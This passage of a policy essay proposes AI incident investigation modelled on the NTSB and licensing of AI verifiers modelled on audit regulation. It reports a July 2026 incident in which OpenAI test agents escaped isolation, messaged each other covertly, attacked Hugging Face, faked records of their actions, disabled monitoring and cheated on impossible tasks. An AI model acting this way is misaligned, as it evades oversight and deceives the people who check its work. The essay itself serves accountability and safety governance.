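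Several states have since passed similar laws, although no well-known study shows that Ohio's law reduced breaches. Few published court decisions discuss the defence it provides, perhaps because many data breach cases settle. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a similar bill in 2024, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum. Connecticut's more modest 2021 law protects a business with a recognised security programme only from punitive damages, which are extra sums awarded to punish a defendant. Victims can still recover their losses.

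### Conditions that would limit the damage

A legislature that wants to reward verification could reduce the harm to victims with these conditions:

- The protection covers only the risk and the version of the model that the verifier examined. It ends after a major change until the verifier has checked the model again.
- The developer loses the protection if it misled the verifier, hid a new danger or failed to carry out a required fix. If it obtained the pass by lying, the victim shouldn't have to prove that the lie caused the injury, as Ohio's bill would require.
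- The developer also loses the protection if it missed a danger that reasonable monitoring would have revealed. Otherwise it has a reason not to read complaints.
- The developer, which holds the records, must prove that it met the conditions.
- Victims may see the verifier's full findings, under a court's confidentiality rules, and may tell the jury if a model failed or lost its pass.
- Any protection stronger than admissible evidence is available only if a regulator chose the verifier.
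- A pass doesn't limit what regulators can do, as in Connecticut.

If making verification admissible as evidence attracts too few companies, legislators could add relief from punitive damages before considering anything stronger. A developer facing a large punitive award would value that protection, and the injured child's family could still recover the full cost of her care.

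## Setting up independent investigation of AI incidents

Verifiers will miss some dangers, so somebody has to work out what went wrong after an accident. Unlike an auditor, an investigator may conclude that everyone followed the rules but the rules were inadequate. An auditor could have checked whether OpenAI was following its safety framework when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An investigator would also ask how the agents got out, why nobody stopped them and what other developers should change.

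People are less candid when their answers may be used to punish them. American aviation therefore divides the work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rules, and the courts award damages. NTSB proceedings have no opposing parties and do not assign blame or liability, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*.

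### How the NTSB investigates an accident

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The NTSB's inquiry into the accident shows how the agency works.

An airline must notify the board immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and recorders until investigators take charge of them. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly hides or withholds part of a crashed aircraft can go to prison for up to ten years. In this case the missing panel turned up in a teacher's back garden. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and had recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off.

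The board can also summon witnesses, question them under oath and demand records. Under the U.S. Code, if someone ignores a subpoena, the board can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The board often gets the information it wants without going to court. In March 2024 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Boeing had not named the employees who worked on the door panels, and Boeing supplied the names soon afterwards.

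The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 60 accidents in other kinds of transport. It manages this by borrowing experts from organisations that it designates as "parties", such as the airline, the manufacturer and the unions. A major inquiry can involve more than 100 specialists from a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. The NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the rules:

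- The FAA is a party by law, and the board chooses the rest.
- Parties may send only people with technical expertise, never lawyers, and those people report to the NTSB.
- They help to gather the facts and check the factual reports for mistakes, but they take no part in the analysis.
- They may propose their own findings and recommendations, which go into a public file, the docket, along with the factual reports.

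Boeing's engineers know a Boeing aircraft better than anyone, but their employer may be to blame for an accident. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* questions whether the NTSB, with fewer than 100 aviation investigators, can stay independent while relying on so much outside help. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommended strengthening the party system rather than scrapping it. The NTSB has some control over parties that misbehave. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company gave reporters unreleased details of the door-panel inquiry.

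NTSB staff then draft a report with a finding of probable cause. In major cases, the board's five members vote on it at a public meeting, where the parties cannot address them. Senior staff approve the other reports. Of the 1,436 reports the NTSB adopted in 2025, only 18 went to the members.

In June 2025 the NTSB found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Factory workers had opened the panel for repairs, and nobody had made the required record. The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, rather than error by the workers, and found that weak FAA enforcement had contributed. It made 19 new recommendations.

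A full NTSB investigation usually takes 12 to 24 months, according to the board's *The Investigative Process*, but the board can warn people before it finishes. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the helicopter route 37 days later, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately.

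### Why Congress moved the board out of the Transportation Department

The NTSB began in 1967 as an independent agency within the Department of Transportation. Congress separated it from the department in 1974, reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. The department regulates transport and, through the FAA, runs air traffic control, so an investigator inside it would often have to criticise colleagues. Both the door-panel and the Washington inquiries found fault with arrangements that the FAA was responsible for. The separation did not protect the board from the president, who removed one of its members in 2025.

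AI proposals tend to recombine these jobs. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, developers would report serious incidents to the Under Secretary of Commerce, who would also write the rules and license the verifiers. After an accident, that official would have a reason to overlook a bad rule or a licence they should not have granted. The AI Safety Board that Senators Schatz and Warner have proposed would also sit in the Commerce Department. If its work includes investigating accidents, Congress should make it independent of the department.

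### What happens to the NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB can't order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to follow its recommendations, as Airways' *How NTSB aviation accident investigations work* explains. But recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations the NTSB has closed, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

That percentage leaves out recommendations that are still open, and the board usually takes several years to close one. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, followed 187 aviation recommendations from 2015 to 2019. By January 2025, the NTSB had closed 80 (43%) as satisfactory and 29 (16%) as unsatisfactory. Another 69 (37%) were still open, including 55 where it considered the response acceptable so far. The other nine no longer applied or had been reconsidered by the board.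 After at least five years, recipients had therefore completed fewer than half of the recommendations to the board's satisfaction, well below 82%.

The response to a recommendation also depends on who receives it and what it is about. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) reports that the federal railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations. The FAA once took three days to ban open-door passenger flights with harnesses that people could not quickly release. But the NTSB had to repeat another recommendation seven times before the FAA extended its safety management rules to charter operators in 2024. In July 2026, Homendy was still pressing for action on the 50 recommendations from the Washington inquiry (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

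### Protecting people who give information

Two legal protections encourage people in aviation to talk to accident investigators. The first bars the NTSB's accident reports from lawsuits for damages. If a finding of probable cause could decide a billion-dollar case, the parties would fight over the wording and witnesses would say as little as possible.

Victims can still sue, and they can use the investigators' separate factual reports, which don't include the board's conclusions. Separating facts from conclusions can be awkward. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which one side argued that facts from an investigation were admissible, but the court struck out the board's report and parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

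The second protection covers mistakes that haven't yet caused an accident. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA set up a reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which doesn't regulate pilots, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. These protections don't cover crimes, accidents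 or deliberate violations. NASA has received about two million reports.

AI has no equivalent of NASA's reporting system. Whistleblower laws protect employees from retaliation by their employer, but they do little for an engineer who accidentally switched off a safeguard and wants to warn others. An AI reporting system could follow NASA's rules closely, as long as the body that receives the reports has no power to punish.

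### The Chemical Safety Board

In 1990 Congress modelled the US Chemical Safety Board on the NTSB. It investigates industrial chemical accidents and can issue subpoenas but not fines. Like the NTSB's, its reports cannot be used in damages suits. Its budget is about $14 million a year, roughly a tenth of the NTSB's.

The chemical board has had trouble at almost every stage that goes smoothly in aviation. For its first 22 years it had no rule requiring companies to tell it about accidents, and relied largely on news reports and other agencies. It wrote a rule in 2020, under a court order. After a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, in 2013, federal agents investigating a possible crime controlled the site, and the board complained that they had badly altered it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, fought the board's subpoenas in court. An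 appeals court ruled for the board in 2014, and the board finished its report in 2016.

It has also been politically weak. For part of 2020 it had only one member, and the Trump administration has repeatedly proposed abolishing it. An AI board with a similar budget and a vague right to information could face similar resistance from a developer with good lawyers. Its statute should require immediate notification of incidents and specify who controls the evidence when the police or another agency is also investigating.

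### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

The best-known outside investigation of an AI accident so far had none of these powers. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its own findings, as OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains.

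Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of the investigation unusually openly in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence. OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and compromised the company's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI also requested one of the seven agreed questions. The investigators were not to examine the questions that matter most for preventing another accident: the safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work.

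Within these limits, OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions. The first set had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. They then picked 100 messages at random, looked in their transcripts for the agent that had sent each one, and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

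They also reported serious limits:

- They couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had encrypted it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.
- Agents had faked some of the recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious, but they might have missed better ones.
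- There was far too much text to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack.

OpenAI's right to redact did not cover the general scope and terms of the work. For commercial reasons, the company let Wijk and colleagues quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, though their private report quoted more than 100. They also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after hearing OpenAI's comments. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, which they stand by. But they acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

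The table compares their position with that of an AI board with the NTSB's powers.

| | METR's inquiry | A board with the NTSB's powers |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the inquiry | OpenAI | The board |
| What it covers | Seven agreed questions and 18 days | Whatever the board thinks relevant to the cause |
| Records | What OpenAI chose to supply | Whatever the board demands, with a court's help if necessary |
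| Interviews | Nine researchers, voluntarily | Any witness, under oath if necessary |
| Trade secrets in the report | OpenAI could remove them | The board could publish them to protect health and safety, after hearing the company's objections |
| Final wording | The investigators', subject to OpenAI's redactions | The board's |
| Time | Six days on site; published in four weeks | Usually 12 to 24 months |

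Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, disagreed about its value. One argued that nobody should call it independent and that the law should require investigations of serious incidents. Another thought it much better than having only OpenAI's account. Both are right, and METR's speed was also valuable, because an NTSB inquiry at its usual pace would not have finished until the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

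### California's lawsuit

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that it would never give to an investigator it had invited in. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law, and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the risky practices.

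Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta began investigating after the attack and calls it "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

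The state's lawyers can demand internal emails and question executives under oath, including about the safeguards that METR could not examine. But because they are trying to prove that OpenAI is at fault, they have little reason to investigate causes that don't help their case, such as flaws in a test that other developers also use. The two sides could also settle before most of the evidence becomes public.

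The lawsuit may also make other developers more secretive. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A lawyer for another developer might now advise it to publish less. That is a reason to make incident reports compulsory rather than ban lawsuits, since a ban would leave victims with nothing and remove a reason for developers to be careful.

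Aviation's compromise would work here, but Congress would have to adapt it. The rule about NTSB reports covers only suits for damages, while Bonta is seeking a court order and OpenAI's profits. A law creating an AI board should also keep the board's conclusions out of state lawsuits like Bonta's, and leave the underlying facts available to both sides.

### Proposals for an AI incident board

Most proposals borrow from aviation. METR wants developers to log when their agents misbehave and to have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would be quick to arrange, but the developer would still choose the researchers.

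The legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis wants the European Union to separate incident reports from liability and create independent investigators. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses the idea and supports keeping operators, regulators and investigators apart. It argues that otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a government agency with stronger powers than the NTSB. The agency could obtain all the information it needed to find the cause of an incident, and developers would have to make the security changes it recommended. This would avoid the long waits that follow many NTSB recommendations. However, the agency would then be a regulator, with its own rules to defend after the next accident. In the United States, its members would also be much less likely to be protected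 from dismissal by the president. It would be better for an investigation board to make recommendations and for a separate regulator to respond publicly by a deadline. The Transportation Department already has to respond to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days. An AI law should put developers under the same duty, since there may be no regulator ready to act.

Whichever model Congress chooses, it should create the board by statute, so that the board is harder for a president to close than the Cyber Safety Review Board was.

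### Whether aviation's method suits AI

Even if there are too few AI disasters to learn from, there are plenty of smaller incidents, which aviation investigators also learn from. The harder problem is finding out about them. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the main public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on news and trade reports. Journalists rarely hear about an agent that misbehaves inside a company and does no damage outside it. An investigation board would need both compulsory notification of serious incidents and a confidential system for reporting near misses.

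It would also have to choose its cases carefully. If each investigation used as much computing as METR's inquiry, 80 investigations would cost $32 million in computing alone, more than twice the Chemical Safety Board's budget. It would help to follow the NTSB's practice of sending only a few cases to its members, and to write short reports on the rest.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to investigating AI incidents than it is in aviation, where anyone can see a crashed aircraft. The NTSB's party system could make the problem worse, because a rival invited for its expertise would learn how the developer trains its models. An AI board could use university researchers and independent evaluators instead, and let the developer supply the experts on its own systems. The board should also have the NTSB's power to publish a trade secret when safety requires it. Incidents that involve classified work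 would need investigators with security clearances and a separate public report.

An AI accident can be harder to reconstruct than an aircraft accident because the system may tamper with the evidence, as some of OpenAI's agents did with the record of their actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. Developers should store the logs where the agents can't reach them, and must keep them long enough for an investigation, as the lost cockpit recording from Portland shows. The law should forbid developers to delete the logs or the model after a serious incident.

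A preserved model would let investigators rerun the accident, which is impossible in aviation. According to Wijk and colleagues, an estimated 30–40% of the target programs in the cybersecurity test could not be broken into in the way the instructions required, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. An investigator could repeat the test in a secure environment without the impossible tasks and see whether the agents still cheated. The model might recognise the re-enactment and behave differently, so the result wouldn't be conclusive, but it would be better evidence than transcripts alone. Investigators should also analyse the transcripts with models from a different developer, ideally more than one, to reduce the chance that the analysis is biased towards the AI that caused the accident.

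Even then, investigators may not discover why a model acted as it did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as being at an early stage. But the NTSB could recommend better training, records and inspections without knowing what a Boeing worker was thinking when he left out four bolts. An AI board could similarly recommend removing impossible tasks from tests, isolating agents properly and monitoring shared systems while researchers continued to argue about what had happened inside the model.

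The investigating body would have to work quickly, since a developer may replace a model before a 12-month investigation ends. A preliminary account of the facts within 30 days, with any urgent recommendations, would reach other developers while they were still running similar tests.

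## Licensing and inspecting the verifiers

An investigation into an AI accident may find that a verifier had passed a safeguard that never worked. Finding careless verifiers before an accident is a regulator's job, and it has four main tools:

1. Entry tests keep out applicants that lack skill or independence.
2. Repeat checks of finished work catch verifiers that cut corners.
3. Discipline, such as a fine or compulsory retraining, gives a verifier a reason to improve.
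4. Loss of the licence removes a verifier that doesn't.

The AI laws that American states passed in 2026 deal mostly with entry and removal. American audit regulation relies much more on repeat checks.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

Before 2002 the big American audit firms reviewed one another, and no large firm ever failed a review. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review around the time Enron, Andersen's client, collapsed. The profession funded the body that supervised these reviews, and in 2000 refused to pay for special reviews of whether firms were obeying the independence rules.

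Congress replaced this system with the PCAOB. Only two of its five members may be current or former accountants. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many of its members have worked for developers.

Each year the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its staff choose some audits because they look risky and others at random, and the firm has no say. Inspectors read the working papers and question the audit team about a few difficult areas, such as how it checked the company's revenue. They rarely redo the audit, but inspectors of AI verifiers could go further and rerun some of the tests.

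The levy on listed companies pays for nearly all of this, and the board can collect it effectively because no registered auditor may sign a clean opinion for a company that is behind on its share. Fines go to scholarships for accounting students, so the board earns nothing by punishing more firms.

In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39% of the audits it examined, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The board picks riskier audits, so the average audit is probably better, and the companies' accounts may still have been correct. But 20% is a lot for the richest firms in a mature profession after two decades of inspections. AI verifiers, with newer methods and no agreed standard, will probably do worse at first.

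Inspection seems to improve audits. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, including some from countries that refused to let the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspect local auditors. Auditors that the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' profit announcements after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Neither study was a randomised trial, and countries that refuse inspections may differ in other ways.

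The board has been weaker at discipline. In 2019 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 seriously defective audits that the board had found at the four largest US audit firms. The board had brought only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their staff, with fines totaling $6.5 million.

Inspection plans can also leak. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB who helped it obtain confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019. An AI inspectorate would be just as exposed, since its staff could easily go to work for a verifier next. It should decide what to inspect as late as possible and tell very few people.

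### Attempts to shrink or abolish the PCAOB

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. Supporters argued that the two bodies duplicated each other's work. Opponents feared that experienced inspectors would leave and that the board's agreement on inspecting Chinese audit firms would lapse. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the Senate dropped it.

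The SEC can shrink the board without Congress, because it approves the board's budget and, since *Free Enterprise Fund*, can dismiss its members at will. It approved a budget of about $362 million for 2026, roughly 9% less than for 2025. The levy guarantees funding for whatever budget the SEC approves, but not that the budget will be adequate. A law creating an inspectorate for AI verifiers should therefore set both a source of funding and a minimum amount of inspection, such as one assessment in five.

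### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices. From 1997, one of them, TÜV Rheinland, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. For years, PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often, and French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, several hundred thousand women worldwide had PIP implants.

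TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. The inspectors never tested an implant or examined the purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices, examine a manufacturer's records or arrive unannounced unless they had evidence of a problem. A French appeal court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

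The missing safeguard was a check that PIP, the breast-implant maker, couldn't prepare for. EU law now requires an unannounced visit to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years, with tests of sample products. An AI verifier could similarly test the public version of a model on a day it chooses, and compare the developer's computing bills with the training runs it has disclosed. The regulator should make such checks a condition of the licence, because a verifier that adds them voluntarily becomes less attractive to developers.

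### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, and the FAA could never afford to employ them all. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role around the time of the 737 MAX, while the FAA office that supervised them had about 45.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Late in development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, though a faulty reading from a single sensor could still trigger it. Some of the FAA officials responsible for approving the aircraft did not fully understand the change. One MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, both after the software activated wrongly, killing 346 people in total. A panel of international regulators later concluded that the FAA had not known enough about how the software worked.

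The missing safeguard in this case was a new review by the FAA itself after the design changed. The Boeing employees also lacked protection from their managers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure. In 2020 Congress made it illegal for Boeing to interfere with these employees' work for the FAA.

Licensed verifiers (IVOs) would not be the developer's employees, so the FRONTIER Act avoids the worst of this arrangement, but it could still reproduce the FAA's shortage of staff. If the Under Secretary of Commerce has only a few technical experts, they will have to take most of what IVOs tell them on trust. The bill lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment after a substantial change to a model, but someone in the department has to notice that the change matters.

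### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reported. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Government Operations Agency then has until 1 January 2028 to decide what an auditor must show to become an independent verification organization (IVO).

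Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its methods and how it handles conflicts of interest. An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must have no "operational or management dependence" on that company. The agency will have to decide how broadly to apply this rule. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article reposted by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, points out that METR relied on free computing from OpenAI for its Hugging Face inquiry. An IVO that can't afford to analyse the evidence without the developer's help is arguably dependent on that developer.

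SB 813 also requires procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its status. The agency must consider factors including misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. But the law does not require it to re-examine finished assessments. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but an IVO could report all of this accurately and still do poor work. The working groups that advise on the rules must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so developers will help write the requirements their own verifiers must meet to qualify.

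From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls that state law requires to join a public register first (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Registration does little to screen auditors. An auditor lists its certifications, explains its methods and describes itself in up to 500 words.

The duties after registration are more useful:

- An auditor may not check its own work, such as a control that it designed for the client.
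- It may not assign anyone who had a material role in the subject of the audit as the client's employee in the previous 12 months.
- Its report must list what it couldn't examine and any important gaps in the evidence.
- It must keep the evidence behind its findings for ten years.
- It may not punish employees who report its misconduct to the state.

An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The enacted law stops the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting such a job only while they work on it, so they can apply as soon as they finish.

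The agency may investigate complaints, and can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or object. Complaints are a poor way to find lenient audits, because the client has no reason to complain about one and outsiders rarely see the evidence. An auditor's own employees are the most likely to complain, so the ban on retaliation is important.

The law has separate provisions for licensed accountants, who are treated as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own professional standards. If an accountant breaks the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. The board can recognise a conflict of interest, but it may struggle to judge whether a test of a chatbot's safeguards was sound.

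The agency can charge auditors only the reasonable cost of running the system. It estimated that cost at $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 500 auditors registered and shared that cost equally, each would pay $10,000 to $20,000. If only 20 did, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000, which could drive out small specialists. A levy on developers would avoid this problem.

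### Virginia's study and Connecticut's pilot

Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations (IVOs) but has not created a licence for them. The governor approved the bill, HB 797, on 8 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). Under the text in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), a legislative commission must consider whether the state should develop a framework for IVOs. If the commission recommends one, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible and which agency could run it. Its report was due on 1 November 2026. The legislature provided $25,000 for the work, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That is too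 little to fund much original research. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

Connecticut will have a small working scheme. The governor signed HB 5222 on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026), three months before California passed a framework that its sponsor called the first in the nation. Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs for the pilot, which runs from October 2027 to March 2031.

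Applicants under the Connecticut General Assembly's law propose their own definition of acceptable risk, along with measurements and targets for judging whether the models they verify meet it. This approach suits common harms, because the department can check the results. An applicant could promise that the chatbots it verifies will give a dangerous medicine dose in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, and the department could later check that figure. The approach would work badly for catastrophes, which are too rare for their rate to be measured.

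The department can suspend or remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a material deficiency in the IVO's methods, standards or process. An IVO that did careful work should therefore not be removed for bad luck. The department can also remove an IVO for ineffective checks or simply in the public interest. The law provides no special funding for this oversight. The official evaluation is due by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot starts, and there may not be enough harms to count by then.

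### When an IVO would lose its federal licence

The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Under Secretary license an IVO only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry. Every element of the IVO's plan would also have to be adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk. The plan covers the IVO's tests, its staff and subcontractors, and how it will keep its methods up to date.

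The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence after finding any of the following:

1. The plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The IVO departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work.
3. A change compromised its independence from the AI industry.
4. Models it had verified fell short of acceptable risk.
5. Advances in technology made its methods obsolete.
6. It failed to meet its obligations under the bill's section on IVOs.

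Under the fourth ground, it would be enough for the Under Secretary to find that a verified model's expected benefits did not outweigh its catastrophic risk, even if no disaster had occurred. The bill doesn't define "verified". An IVO reports on a developer's safety practices rather than certifying each model, so the word might cover every model the IVO has assessed, including ones it criticised.

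An exception protects an IVO whose client ignored its warnings. The IVO must prove that it identified the problem in a formal report, that its recommended fixes were adequate, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not carry them out, rather than because of any deficiency in the IVO's work.

Suppose an IVO reports that people can get past a developer's biological weapons filter and recommends a second filter. If the developer refuses to install it, the IVO keeps its licence, provided it can show that the second filter would have been good enough. If the developer installs the second filter and that also fails, the IVO could lose its licence even though it was the first to report the problem. A telephone call to the developer wouldn't count as a warning, so IVOs have a strong reason to put their concerns in writing.

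| | PCAOB | California | Connecticut | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Firms register with the board; states license accountants | A register for auditors; a test of expertise for IVOs | Up to five approved IVOs | A finding that the IVO is independent and its plan adequate |
| Repeat checks | Yearly, or at least every three years for smaller firms | None scheduled; investigations follow complaints | None scheduled; IVOs share data and report yearly | None scheduled; the Under Secretary may order one |
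| Penalties short of removal | Fines, suspensions, compulsory training | Suspension of IVOs | Suspension | None stated for IVOs; regulations could add some |
| Removal | After a hearing, with an appeal to the SEC | Auditors get notice and a chance to fix the problem or object; IVO procedures due by 2028 | At the commissioner's discretion | Compulsory after any of the listed findings |

### Whether the threat makes verifiers careful or defensive

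Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that IVOs would have good reason to work carefully, because they would want to protect their reputation and could lose their licence for biased or shoddy assessments. The second reason is more convincing, because developers choose their IVO and King himself expects them to avoid one that is slow or expensive, as a thorough IVO may well be.

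A harsh penalty for missing a danger can also produce longer reports instead of better tests. Suppose an IVO suspects a weakness but thinks it has only a small chance, s, of being real. If the IVO leaves out a real weakness, it loses a licence worth V. Adding a warning costs it c. A cautious IVO would add the warning whenever

s × V > c

If an IVO could lose a $50 million licence by missing a real problem, and a warning takes $10,000 of staff time, it has a financial reason to report anything with more than a one in 5,000 chance of being real. An engineer who receives 80 such warnings can't tell which three matter. Credit rating agencies reacted similarly when Congress made them easier to sue. Their ratings became more pessimistic but no more accurate.

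The wish to please the client doesn't remove this pressure, because an IVO can satisfy both in one report. It can please the developer by concluding that the overall risk is acceptable, and help to protect its licence by listing every conceivable weakness in an appendix. It would also be tempted to recommend the most drastic fix, withdrawing the model, because that always deals with the danger the model poses. The developer would probably ignore that advice, and the exception would then protect the IVO.

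Congress could discourage padding by requiring IVOs to rank weaknesses by severity and state their confidence in each. IVOs could then be penalised for false alarms as well as missed dangers when their work is rechecked. The Gujarat trial paid auditors for accuracy, so they would have lost money by exaggerating pollution, just as they did by hiding it. Congress should also borrow Connecticut's condition that a failure must reflect a deficiency in the verifier's methods. An IVO would then be safe if it had used the best methods available at the time and a competent rival would also have missed the danger.

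### What happens if only a few verifiers are qualified

A regulator can't easily revoke a licence if nobody can take over the work. Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large audit firms. Three years later one of them, KPMG, admitted helping wealthy clients evade taxes, and prosecutors let it pay $456 million instead of indicting it. Many observers thought the prosecutors feared reducing four firms to three.

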